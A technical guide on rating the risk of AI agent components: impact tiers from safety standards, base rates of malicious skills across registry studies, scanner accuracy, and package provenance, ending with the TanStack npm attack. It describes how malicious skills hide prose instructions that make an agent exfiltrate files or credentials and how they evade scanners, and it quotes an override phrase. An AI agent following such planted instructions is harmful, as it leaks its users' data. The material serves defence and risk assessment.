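US federal agencies rate their systems under *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard usually called FIPS 199. An agency considers three kinds of loss: disclosure of information (confidentiality), improper alteration or destruction (integrity) and disruption of access (availability). It rates each one low if the effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic, which includes any loss of life.

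The agency rates every type of information on the system separately and then takes the highest value for each kind of loss, which NIST calls the high-water mark. In one of its examples, a power plant's control system holds live sensor data and routine office records. Disclosing the sensor data would do no harm, but altering or losing it would have a high impact. The office records rate low for every kind of loss. The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak could also reveal how the system works.

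KirkpatrickPrice's *Determining Impact to Your Assets* explains that a companion standard, FIPS 200, uses the highest of the three ratings as the overall level, rather than an average. An agent connected to nine harmless data sources and one patient database gets the same rating as an agent connected only to the patient database.

For simplicity, FIPS 199 assumes that rating the information covers the worst case, so nobody has to rate the programs. That assumption is unsafe for agents, because an agent might hold nothing confidential and still be able to send mail as the finance director. The question about actions is therefore separate from the question about data. FIPS 199 also rates every system at least low, since any system has functions that need protecting, so it has no equivalent of tier 1.

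### Industrial safety: target failure rates

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that shuts off the inflow when a chemical reactor overheats. It is the only one of the three standards that sets numerical targets for its levels. Engineers work out how much a safety function must reduce the risk, then assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Functional safety*, a university text (Lundteigen, 2026), gives the target ranges. The last column below converts the hourly rates into years.

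| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously | The hourly rate as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
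| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate anything that reliable, though many railway signalling functions meet it. A SIL applies to one specific function, such as shutting off the inflow, so a supplier's claim that a whole product is "SIL 3" is incomplete unless it names the function.

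All three standards are dated, and two are being revised. The only final version of FIPS 199 that NIST lists is still the 2004 text. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is also still current. Voting on the third edition of its first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entry (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2015 version of IEC 62304 is current too. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) describes a draft that would replace the three classes with two levels by merging B and C, but the Johner Institute thinks publication may slip to 2029. The merger would be a poor model for components, because tiers should record whether an attacker could kill someone or only cause a minor injury.

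### What an attacker does to a failure rate

The failure rates in the SIL table describe accidents, so they are a poor basis for limits on tier 4 components, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure.

Lundteigen gives the example of a safety function that fails once in every 200 times it is needed. If it is needed once a year, an accident follows about once in 200 years. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter on how the industrial standards deal with attacks, describes an intruder who makes a reactor overheat every day, when it was expected to overheat once a year. If the safety function kept failing at the same rate, there would be 365 ÷ 200, or about 1.8, accidents a year. An intruder who first disables the safety function needs to overheat the reactor only once to cause an accident. The 200-year estimate no longer holds in either case, even though the equipment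 is as reliable as before.

Two independent safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100 will fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if one stolen password switches off both, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of the password being stolen.

IEC's draft third edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) states that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the design or code rather than from parts wearing out. A malicious line of code in a package is closer to a systematic fault than to a worn part, because it is present in every copy and runs whenever its conditions are met. The draft requires engineers to consider malevolent action when they analyse hazards, but it leaves the countermeasures to other standards. The book chapter judged the 2010 edition's security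 clauses inadequate against weaknesses that investigators had already found at nuclear power plants.

The levels therefore carry over, since it still makes sense to demand stronger evidence and tighter limits where the consequences are worse. The failure rates don't, because an attacker can choose when a component with a clean history starts misbehaving. For example, the first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp worked as advertised before a malicious one was released.

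### When a low tier leads to a high one

Security specialists object, with good reason, that any scheme of this kind understates the risk if it rates only the first machine an attacker enters. Attackers usually collect passwords and tokens there and use them to get into more valuable systems. The book chapter gives the example of some industrial plants that link the staff rota to the control system, so that employees can log in to the controls only during their shifts. The rota usually has weaker protection, and anyone who breaks into it can use the link to reach the controls.

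Credentials should count toward an application's tier. The assessor lists every credential the component could read and the system each one gives access to, then does the same for the credentials stored in those systems, until the list stops growing. The application takes the highest tier of anything on the list. A footnote in FIPS 199 contains a version of this rule, requiring agencies to protect password files and cryptographic key information to the level of the most sensitive data on the system. The footnote covers a single system, but a developer's password file may give access to dozens.

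When applied honestly, the rule can put almost everything in a high tier. If one login opens every system in a company, each laptop belongs in the same tier as the payment system. This is accurate, but the tiers no longer distinguish between applications. Separating the credentials then takes far less work than treating every small script as critical.

The rule also misses routes that need no credential, such as the settings files that the Tensorlake worm left in shared code repositories. Write access to anything a more important system will later load should therefore count as a credential for that system. The list will still be incomplete, because few people remember every browser session they have left open, so an application close to a boundary between tiers is safer in the higher one.

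### One calendar tool in three places

Suppose that three people install the same calendar tool, which reads and creates events. The details of the three installations are invented.

| Question | Hobby assistant on a spare laptop | Developer's workstation | Hospital scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets and personal data | One calendar key, the owner's appointments | SSH keys, cloud credentials, a token for publishing on npm | Every patient's name, contact details and clinic |
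| Actions | Change events, send invitations | Anything the developer can do, including releasing software | Book, move and cancel appointments |
| Beyond undoing | Disclosure of the appointments | A malicious release that others have installed | Disclosure, treatment that comes too late |
| Others hurt | A few friends | Everyone who installs the developer's packages | Patients |
| Time to notice | Days | Hours to weeks | Possibly not until a patient deteriorates |
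| Tier | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The hobby assistant belongs in tier 2, though many people would call it disposable, because it holds a real calendar that shows when the house is empty. It would drop to tier 1 if the appointments were made up and its key gave access to nothing else. If the laptop's browser is still signed in to the owner's work account, the tier rises to that of whatever the account can access.

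On the workstation, the publishing token puts the application in tier 3, and the calendar hardly affects the rating. Even a tool that only changed the screen colour would be in tier 3 if it ran with access to that token. If the developer ran the tool under a separate account with no access to the token, the keys or the code, the application would fall to tier 2. If the packages end up in infusion pumps, it is in tier 4.

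The hospital's scheduling tool does not treat patients, and such software often falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so IEC 62304 may not apply to it. The standard's reasoning is still relevant, because a component that cancels the follow-up for a suspected tumour without anyone noticing can delay treatment by months, using only the access the agent normally has.

The hospital could lower the application's tier by adding a control outside the agent. Every night, a separate program with credentials the agent can't reach could compare doctors' referrals with the bookings, and a clerk could telephone each patient whose urgent appointment was missing or had been moved. If that check works reliably, serious injury is no longer a credible result and the application falls to tier 3. It can't go lower because it involves patients' records. Running the same check inside the agent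 would not lower the tier, because the component that cancelled the appointment could also suppress the warning.

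## Estimating how likely a component is to be harmful

Sorting an application into a tier means assuming that the component is hostile. The next step is to estimate how likely that is. The estimate starts from a base rate, the share of similar components that turn out to be harmful, and moves up or down with evidence about the particular component, such as a scan result or its author's record. Published base rates for malicious skills range from 0.1% to 12%, so the base rate needs to be chosen with some care.

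### Why the counts differ a hundredfold

The 12% figure comes from Koi's audit of ClawHub on 1 February 2026, which found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. Nearly all of the malicious skills used the fake-prerequisite trick of the ClawHavoc campaign, whose largest upload had arrived the day before.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter method and found a far lower rate of malicious skills, 157 of 98,380, or 0.16%. The researchers collected the skills in January from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and logged what it did. Two researchers then examined the 762 that did something suspicious and counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed. The registries later removed all 157.

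The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. The team rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% of them to be missed attacks, which would mean about 80 more across all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93% of the rechecked sample contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds. A dormant trigger doesn't prove malice, but the tests didn't show what those skills would do once triggered.

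Three other teams used a scanner to pick candidates and then checked them by hand. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, used their own scanner on 150,108 skills from seven registries, which flagged 620, and they confirmed 400. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, narrowed a ClawHub snapshot of 20 April to 2,473 candidates and confirmed 627. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, set their scanner to minimise false alarms and confirmed 131. Each count leaves out any harmful skills that the team's scanner missed.

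ClawHub had labelled 206 of the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' 31 May snapshot "malicious". A language model, GPT-5.5 in nearly every case, assigned these labels based on scanner results and metadata. Some of the 206 are tools that ClawHub prohibits but that would not necessarily harm the person who installs them, such as one for getting past websites' bot detection.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Basis for the count |
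|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, 1 February | 341 | 11.9% | Security company's audit |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub, 20 April | 627 | 0.95% | Scanner, test runs, manual review |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May | 206 | 0.31% | Automated verdicts |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 in seven registries | 400 | 0.27% | Scanner, manual review |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two registries, January | 157 | 0.16% | Pattern search, test runs, manual review |
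| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 in three marketplaces | 131 | 0.10% | Scanner, manual review |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from a few uploaders. Two publishers account for 88% of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. One of them contributed 354, the same number that a single account uploaded during ClawHavoc, and OpenClaw's community had reportedly removed that batch by early February. The April snapshot therefore probably includes skills that users could no longer install. Without those two publishers, 75 malicious skills remain among roughly 65,600, or 0.11%. Koi's audit and the April study seem to have counted largely the same upload, but the April study divided its count by a total 23 times as large.

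The percentage of skills reported as malicious can mislead even when the count is right, because it also depends on the registry total used. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on auditing skills with small language models, repeats Cisco's statement that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. That percentage implies a registry of about 4,000 skills. Koi counted a similar number, 824, but that was less than 8% of ClawHub, which had more than 10,700 skills by then.

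The rate of malicious skills also differs between registries. Using the same scanner and reviewers for both, Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 on ClawHub (0.6%) but only 7 among 30,789 on skills.sh (0.02%). A low count doesn't guarantee that a registry is safe, though, since Zenity found the cloned skills on skills.sh.

The estimated rate also depends on what counts as "malicious". *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used automated detection on 31,132 skills from the two registries that Liu and colleagues searched a month later. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), it found likely malicious intent in about one skill in twenty, some 30 times the rate confirmed by test runs and manual review. Even with manual review, two reviewers working for Etteib and colleagues could not agree on 121 of 359 flagged skills. Counting every disputed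 skill as malicious would nearly double that study's rate, to 0.19%.

For an arbitrary skill from a public registry, a base rate between 0.1% and 1% is defensible, and 0.3% is a reasonable single figure. During an active campaign, the rate may be 30 or 40 times higher. These rates cover only skills that were malicious when examined. None of the studies measures how often benign skills later become malicious, so an estimate for a full year of use has to add an allowance for that risk.

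### Flaws are far more common than malice

The best-known finding of *Agent Skills in the Wild* is that 26.1% of the skills it studied contained at least one vulnerability. Liu and colleagues point out that this figure counts skills with potentially risky patterns, without separating malice from developers' mistakes or checking whether the suspicious code ever runs. Even so, news reports sometimes present it as the share of dangerous skills.

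In July and August 2026, Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skill listings and found evidence in half of them that the skill could run shell commands. Seven in ten had at least one such elevated capability, while about one in twenty received a verdict of malicious or suspicious. A skill for deploying software has to run commands, so this capability is a measure of how much damage a skill could do and is only weak evidence of its author's intent.

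Flaws and malice need separate estimates, because a flaw does no harm until an attacker exploits it. Nobody has measured how often attackers exploit flawed skills, but suppose they exploit 1 in 100 in a given year. With 26% of skills flawed, attackers would exploit 0.26% of all skills a year, about the same as the base rate for malice.

Research on MCP servers deals almost exclusively with flaws. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested servers that anyone could reach over the internet in July 2026. He probed 414 of 640 confirmed servers and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including ways to inject database commands and to reach a cloud provider's internal credentials service. One server can have several vulnerabilities, so the number of vulnerable servers may be lower than 68. He also found that 91.8% of the probed servers did not use OAuth, a standard way to control who may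 connect. This is far more concerning for a server that can query a company's database than for one that serves weather data.

The population changes fast, too. Within three days, 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared. The study also leaves out servers that run on the user's own machine, which is how many people use MCP.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) instead searched the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Of the 119 records that mentioned MCP up to February 2026, only 24 concerned the protocol itself, and 21 of those were rated critical or high. These are counts of reported vulnerabilities, without a total from which to calculate a rate. Neither study gives a rate for malicious MCP servers, so anyone who needs one has to use the figures for skills and should treat the result as a guess.

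### What a scan looks at

Scanners use four methods, often in combination, and each method misses different things.

- Malware signatures. VirusTotal passes files to about 70 antivirus engines, which compare them with known malware, and checks the reputation of any web addresses. This works well against reused malware. It does little against new code or a harmful instruction in plain English.
- Static rules. A program searches the text and code for patterns such as a download piped straight into a shell, or a read of a credentials file. Rules are quick and give the same answer every time, but an attacker can reword the skill to avoid them, and a manual that warns about an attack can match the rule for it.
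- Model-based reading. A language model judges whether the skill's actions fit its stated purpose. It can understand prose, but the attacker's prose is then part of its input and may mislead it. Length is another problem. When Etteib and colleagues had a model read whole skills, it caught 37 of 82 disguised malicious ones. When a smaller model first picked out the five passages most likely to steer an agent, the same judge caught 68.
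- Test execution. The scanner runs the skill in an isolated environment with fake credentials and watches. A fake key arriving at a stranger's server is about as good as evidence gets. But a test only shows what happened during the test, and an attacker can make the code wait or check whether it is in a sandbox.

An example from Zhao and colleagues shows why scanning methods struggle with skills in particular. A skill for editing PowerPoint files includes an instruction that the agent must run a backup script after saving. The script uploads the presentation to an outside server. Viewed separately, the instruction looks like good practice and the script looks like any other uploader. Two rule-based scanners classified the skill as benign. Three model-based scanners either missed the threat or gave a different result when the researchers changed the underlying model.

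### Three scanners that rarely agree

ClawHub runs three scanners on nearly every skill: VirusTotal, a set of static rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for excessive permissions and undisclosed behaviour. Koc and colleagues compared their results on the 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7%, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static rules 6.6%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 0.69% of all skills.

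The scanners look for different things, so their low agreement doesn't discredit them. Among the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Those 14 were 0.04% of the 32,856 skills SkillSpector flagged, well below the 0.31% of skills with a malicious verdict in the registry as a whole. Anyone who treated a SkillSpector flag as a malware alarm would have avoided the half of ClawHub with fewer malicious verdicts. SkillSpector's flags are advisories about how much a skill can do, and many apply to benign skills with broad access.

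These percentages don't measure the scanners' accuracy, because the model that issued the verdicts saw the scanners' results first. VirusTotal's good results may partly reflect how much weight the model gave them. No scanner flagged 50 of the 206 skills the model judged malicious, and for those the model relied on information about their origin and moderation history.

No simple rule for combining the three scanners' results works well. Blocking every skill with at least one flag would exclude 52.8% of the registry and still let those 50 through. Blocking only the skills that all three flag would let nearly everything through, because VirusTotal and SkillSpector seldom flag the same malicious skill.

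### Testing scanners against known answers

Measuring detection accuracy requires skills already known to be malicious or benign. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills, of which 703 came from the wild and 27 from scanners' test suites. A language model modified not to refuse requests generated the other 3,214 by planting attacks in copies of ordinary skills. A coding agent ran each generated skill in a sandbox, and the skill entered the benchmark only if system logs or a second model confirmed the intended behaviour. For comparison, the team added 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which it treated as benign.

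| Scanner | Share of all 3,944 malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged, of 4,000 | Share of the 703 wild skills caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a model | 98.4% | 937 (23%) | 97.0% of the commonest type |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 92.7% | 1,465 (37%) | 98.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (16%) | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2%) | 77.2% |
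| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) | 87.9% |

VirusTotal ranks near the bottom or near the top depending on the test set, because of what the wild collection contains. Two accounts uploaded 81% of that collection, and 87% of it delivers conventional malware, mostly through a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal catches 99.3% of the skills that deliver such malware, but only 3 of the 33 wild skills that steal credentials directly. A buyer's ranking of these products would therefore depend on whether they want protection from last winter's campaign or are worried about the next one.

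Attacks written purely as instructions are the hardest to catch. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of the attacks in code and 74.8% of those in prose, but only 35.8% of the skills that just slant the agent's output. The model-based scanners ran on small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 mini, and stronger models may do better. Wang and colleagues found that their own scanner's detection rate ranged from 70% to 95% depending on the model it used.

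VirusTotal's four false alarms seem to understate its false-alarm rate. The benign skills in the test set had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so many of the skills it would have wrongly flagged were missing. Across the whole registry, in the data from Koc and colleagues, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ended up with a clean verdict. The true rate probably lies between the test set's rate and 4.4%.

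### How often scanners cry wolf

False alarms matter because people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. Workloft, which runs a fleet of AI agents, used SkillSpector to scan everything its agents load or might load. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, report 276 high or critical findings across 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read every finding and found nothing malicious. Seven findings described real weaknesses, and the other 269 came from things like documentation, test files and skills that quote "ignore previous instructions" to tell the agent to disregard it.

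They also planted ten malicious skills, and the scanner blocked nine. Used as a gate, it would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless units, so they treat a block as a request for human review. The gate blocks on any serious finding, whereas SkillSpector's default pass mark would have let four of the ten planted skills through. The sample is small, and they used only the static rules, not the optional language model.

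Scanner makers' figures for their own tools deserve some suspicion. On a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built from 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, their scanner wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones, while five rival tools flagged between 10% and 50%. Zhao and colleagues then tested the same scanner on their own benchmark, where their own scanner performed best. Wang and colleagues' scanner still caught about 94% of the malicious skills, but the reported accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged around 60% of the benign ones. The two tests used different skills and models, so both results could be correct, but a buyer can't expect either to hold on another set of skills.

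The largest correction to marketplace flag rates comes from *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). At the time of the study, three marketplaces, ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, flagged 46.8%, 23% and 6% of their skills, respectively. The team compared 2,887 flagged skills with the GitHub projects around them. For example, a script that reads cloud credentials makes sense inside a mature project for managing cloud servers. After this comparison, only 15 of the skills (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

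This check probably clears too many skills. If someone stole a maintainer's password and planted a malicious skill in an established project, the project's context would make the skill look safe. The check also needs a GitHub project, which uploads like the ClawHavoc batch may not have because ClawHub hosts skills itself. The result is good evidence that most flags are false alarms, but weaker evidence that the cleared skills are safe.

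### From a scan result to a probability

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the scan. Let *p* be the share of skills that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, and *f* the share of benign skills that it wrongly flags. Then:

- chance that a flagged skill is malicious = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))
- chance that a passed skill is malicious = (1 − *s*)*p* ÷ ((1 − *s*)*p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*))

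Take a base rate of 0.3% and an invented scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 3% of benign ones. Among 100,000 skills the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Benign | 2,991 | 96,709 | 99,700 |
| Total | 3,261 | 96,739 | 100,000 |

Of the 3,261 skills the scanner flags, 270 are malicious, or about 8%. Of the 96,739 it passes, 30 are malicious, or about 0.03%. Installing only skills that pass cuts the risk to a tenth, even though more than nine in ten of the scanner's alarms are false. Benign skills outnumber malicious ones by more than 300 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are malicious skills caught.

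Most of the scanners in the *MalSkillBench* test have higher false-alarm rates than the invented one. With Sentry's figures, a flag would mean a 1.3% chance of malice, but a pass would lower the chance to about 1 in 16,000. On the full benchmark, VirusTotal's flags are more informative than its passes. A pass only lowers the chance from 0.3% to 0.24%. Nobody has established VirusTotal's false-alarm rate, and a flag would mean a 39% chance of malice if the rate is 0.1%, but only 1.5% if it is 4.4%.

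Low miss rates are just as hard to verify. Pandey and colleagues read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that their scan had classified as benign, and found no missed threats. At 95% confidence, this shows only that less than about 2.1% of the skills that passed the scan are malicious, because if 2.1% were malicious, a random sample of 140 would still contain none 5% of the time. That upper bound is seven times the base rate of 0.3%. Showing that the share is below 0.03% would require reading about 10,000 skills and finding no threats.

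### Twenty skills instead of one

People usually install more than one component. If each of *n* skills has an independent chance *p* of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 skills at 0.3%, that is 1 − 0.997²⁰, or about 6%. The table compares this with the rate in Koi's audit, using the same invented scanner.

| | Base rate of 0.3% | Koi's audit, 11.9% |
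|---|---|---|
| A flagged skill is malicious | 8% | 80% |
| A passed skill is malicious | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| At least one of 20 unscanned skills is malicious | 6% | 92% |
| At least one of 20 passed skills is malicious | 0.6% | 24% |

The scanner has the same error rates in both columns, but most of its alarms are false in ordinary times and correct during a campaign. Someone who has learned from months of false alarms to dismiss them will then be wrong four times out of five. A clean scan is also weaker evidence of safety during a campaign, because a set of 20 skills that pass still has a one in four chance of including a malicious one.

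False alarms also increase with the number of skills checked. At a 3% false-alarm rate, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm among 20 benign skills. At Sentry's 23% rate, the user should expect four or five, and someone has to read them all.

### Where this arithmetic breaks down

The calculation treats each installation as a random draw from the registry, but users search for specific things, and attackers choose names and subjects to match those searches. Of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected in the wild, 35% targeted cryptocurrency. A person who installs wallet tools therefore faces a higher rate than the registry average, and a person who installs grammar checkers probably faces a lower one. Searching for famous brands doesn't help, because the single actor behind 54% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious mass-produced imitations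 of those brands.

The assumption that skills are independent also fails. Suppose all 20 skills come from one author, and each author has a 0.3% chance of being malicious. The expected number of malicious skills is still 0.06, but the chance of having at least one is now 0.3% instead of 6%, and if it happens, all 20 are malicious. Using fewer authors therefore makes harm less likely but more severe. This is a good trade for a tier 1 machine, and an even better one where a single malicious skill is enough to cause the worst harm, because the other 19 add little.

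Scanner errors are also correlated. If two scanners like the invented one made independent errors, a skill that both flagged would have a 73% chance of being malicious, and a skill that both passed would be almost certainly safe. But an attack hidden in prose can get past every tool that mainly checks code, and AIR's landing-page skill passed every scanner the company tried. A second scanner helps most when it uses a different method from the first.

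Attackers also adapt to scanners. SkillSpector is open source, so anyone can run it on a malicious skill before publishing and keep rewriting the skill until it passes. Alfred and Bob suspect that their gate caught one planted request to steal data only because it named a particular file, and that a reworded version would have passed. A 90% detection rate is measured on attacks that existed when someone built the test, so it may not hold for later ones. The false-alarm rate is more stable because honest authors aren't trying to change it.

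Detection results may not last, even for known attacks. Wang and colleagues tried to reuse the 157 skills from the study by Liu and colleagues, but could obtain only 57 of them. The published detection software identified 6 of those 57.

Finally, a scan result applies only to the version scanned. If the skill is updated, or new text appears on a website it reads, the estimate returns to the base rate or higher.

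### Popularity and reputation

Most users look at download counts and stars. These are some evidence of safety, since a widely used skill has had more chances for someone to notice a problem. But the cloned skills on skills.sh became popular while they were still harmless. Moderate popularity doesn't guarantee safety either. Pandey and colleagues drew their listings from the middle of the popularity range in two marketplaces, and about one in twenty received a verdict of malicious or suspicious. Popularity may justify a slightly lower estimate for a skill that has been near the top for months, but not for one that merely has a few thousand recent downloads.

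A component's appearance is poor evidence of whether it is harmful. Liu and colleagues found no correlation between the length of a skill's instructions and the number of harmful features in it, and one of the worst skills in their collection was called "math-calculator".

An author's record is more useful, though mostly when it is bad. Malicious skills come in batches, so one confirmed case is a strong reason to refuse everything else from the same account. A clean record is much weaker evidence, because a malicious author can open a new account for free. Etteib and colleagues found 19 malicious skills in five clusters. The skills in each cluster shared the same infrastructure, though their authors appeared unrelated. Checking where a skill sends data can therefore reveal a connection that the author names don't show.

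A good reputation lowers the chance of malice more than the chance of a flaw. Koc and colleagues describe a skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer for controlling a Roku television device. It does what it promises, but it also accepts commands through Telegram and another channel that the author had not clearly disclosed, without clear checks on who sends them. Anthropic created MCP, yet its own server for the version-control program Git had three critical vulnerabilities, according to He and colleagues. One let anyone who could influence the tool's inputs, such as by planting text in a document, run commands on the user's machine. Anthropic fixed it in December 2025.

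An author's reputation is evidence about a component only if that author published it, and attackers can sometimes take over repositories that authors have abandoned. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an attacker could have taken over. 121 skills depended on them, including one with more than 1,000 installs.

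## Checking where a component came from

Provenance helps show whether a component came from the author whose record the user trusts, and software can check much of it automatically. Agents install too many packages for most people to check by hand. Bloom Security estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Those figures exclude the packages' dependencies.

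### From a hash to an attestation

Suppose the calendar tool is an npm package whose source code is on GitHub. Five steps connect the file the agent downloads to that source code.

1. Content hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string. If the download's hash matches the expected one, the file is identical to the one that somebody hashed earlier. npm makes this comparison when it installs a package. A match reveals nothing about who wrote the file. It is also worthless if the expected hash came from the same place as the file, because an attacker who can replace one can usually replace both.
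2. Signature. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. A thief's signature looks the same as the owner's, though. The signer also matters. npm signs every package it distributes, which proves that the file came through npm but not that the calendar tool's author made it.
3. Short-lived build identity. Keys and passwords that last for months are worth stealing, as the leaked publishing tokens in the MemOS attack showed. A build service such as GitHub Actions can instead give each job a signed identity token that records the repository, the branch and the workflow file (the script that defines the job). The job exchanges this token for a signing certificate that expires within minutes. The certificate proves that a job in that repository asked for it. It doesn't prove that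 the job was running only the code its maintainers intended.
4. Attestation. This is a signed statement of provenance that software can check. It ties the package's hash to a repository, a version of the source code, a workflow and a build service. If an attacker controls the build, the attestation can be accurate in every detail while the package is malicious.
5. The installer's check. Someone, or some program, has to compare the attestation with what it should contain. npm has a command, npm audit signatures, that confirms whether attestations are valid, but the command doesn't know which repository the user expected. A package from a stranger's repository can pass.

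Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity token to decide who may upload a package. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the calendar tool. When that workflow runs, npm exchanges the workflow's token for a short-lived publishing credential. npm has offered trusted publishing since July 2025, and it automatically generates attestations for public projects. GitHub (2025), which owns npm, noted that packages built from private repositories can't have them.

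An attestation covers only the files in the package. AIR's landing-page skill could have had a perfect attestation, because the harmful instructions were on a website that the skill directed agents to read. A remote MCP server gives the user no file to hash, so its operator can change the program at any time without the user noticing.

### Build levels and lists of contents

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework for grading how far a user can rely on a build's provenance. Each build level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

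| Level | Requirement | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | A record of how the build took place | Mistakes are easier to trace | Anyone could forge the record |
| Build Level 2 | A hosted build service that signs the record | An impostor can't produce a record that names the real project's repository | One build may affect another, and code inside a build may reach the signing identity |
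| Build Level 3 | Isolation of each build from other builds and from the signing keys | A compromised build can't corrupt later ones or take the keys | Malicious source code and badly designed release processes |

A high build level is therefore a statement about the factory. A malicious author can build malware at Level 3.

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components in a piece of software, usually with their versions and suppliers. It is useful mainly after an incident, when a company needs to know within minutes whether any of its agents contains a poisoned version of a component. A signature on an SBOM proves who made the list, but the list can still omit things, especially code that a skill downloads while running, and it does not show that the listed components are safe.

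### What skill and MCP registries support

Skills have the weakest support for checking origin. The open skill format, as first released, has no field for a signature or an attestation, so an agent that follows the format has nothing to check. A publisher can sign the folder separately, but the user then has to know about the signature and verify it. Skills from a Git repository are somewhat easier to check, because Git identifies each saved state of a project by a hash. A user who records the hash can later confirm that the files haven't changed. Build levels mean little for a skill that consists only of text, because it has no build step.

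The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, holds descriptions of servers, while the code stays on npm, PyPI or elsewhere. Publishers must show that they control a GitHub account or web domain before they can list a server under its name. For an npm package, the registry also checks that the package contains the matching server name. These checks make it harder to impersonate a known company, but they don't show how the code was built. Servers on npm or PyPI can have attestations that provide evidence of this, but a server copied from someone's website may have none.

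### TanStack: malicious packages with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack's JavaScript packages through TanStack's own release process. The malicious versions had valid attestations that named the correct repository, workflow and branch.

The attack had begun the day before, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*. The attacker copied one of TanStack's repositories under a different name and opened a pull request from the copy. A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code, and anyone can open one on a public project. The SLSA project's account describes three weaknesses that the attacker then used in sequence.

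First, TanStack had a workflow that measured the size of its code whenever someone proposed a change. The workflow used a trigger called pull_request_target, which gave it the main repository's privileges, and it ran the proposed code even when that code came from an outsider. The attacker therefore didn't need a maintainer to accept the change.

Second, the malicious code altered a cache, a store of downloaded packages that workflows share to save time. It placed its files where the release workflow would look for them. At the time, GitHub let both workflows use the same cache, even though one handled strangers' code and the other published software.

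Third, when maintainers accepted some unrelated changes, the release workflow started and loaded the poisoned cache. The attacker's code then ran inside a job that had permission to request an identity token. The code searched the memory of the program running the job, found the token and used it to publish directly to npm.

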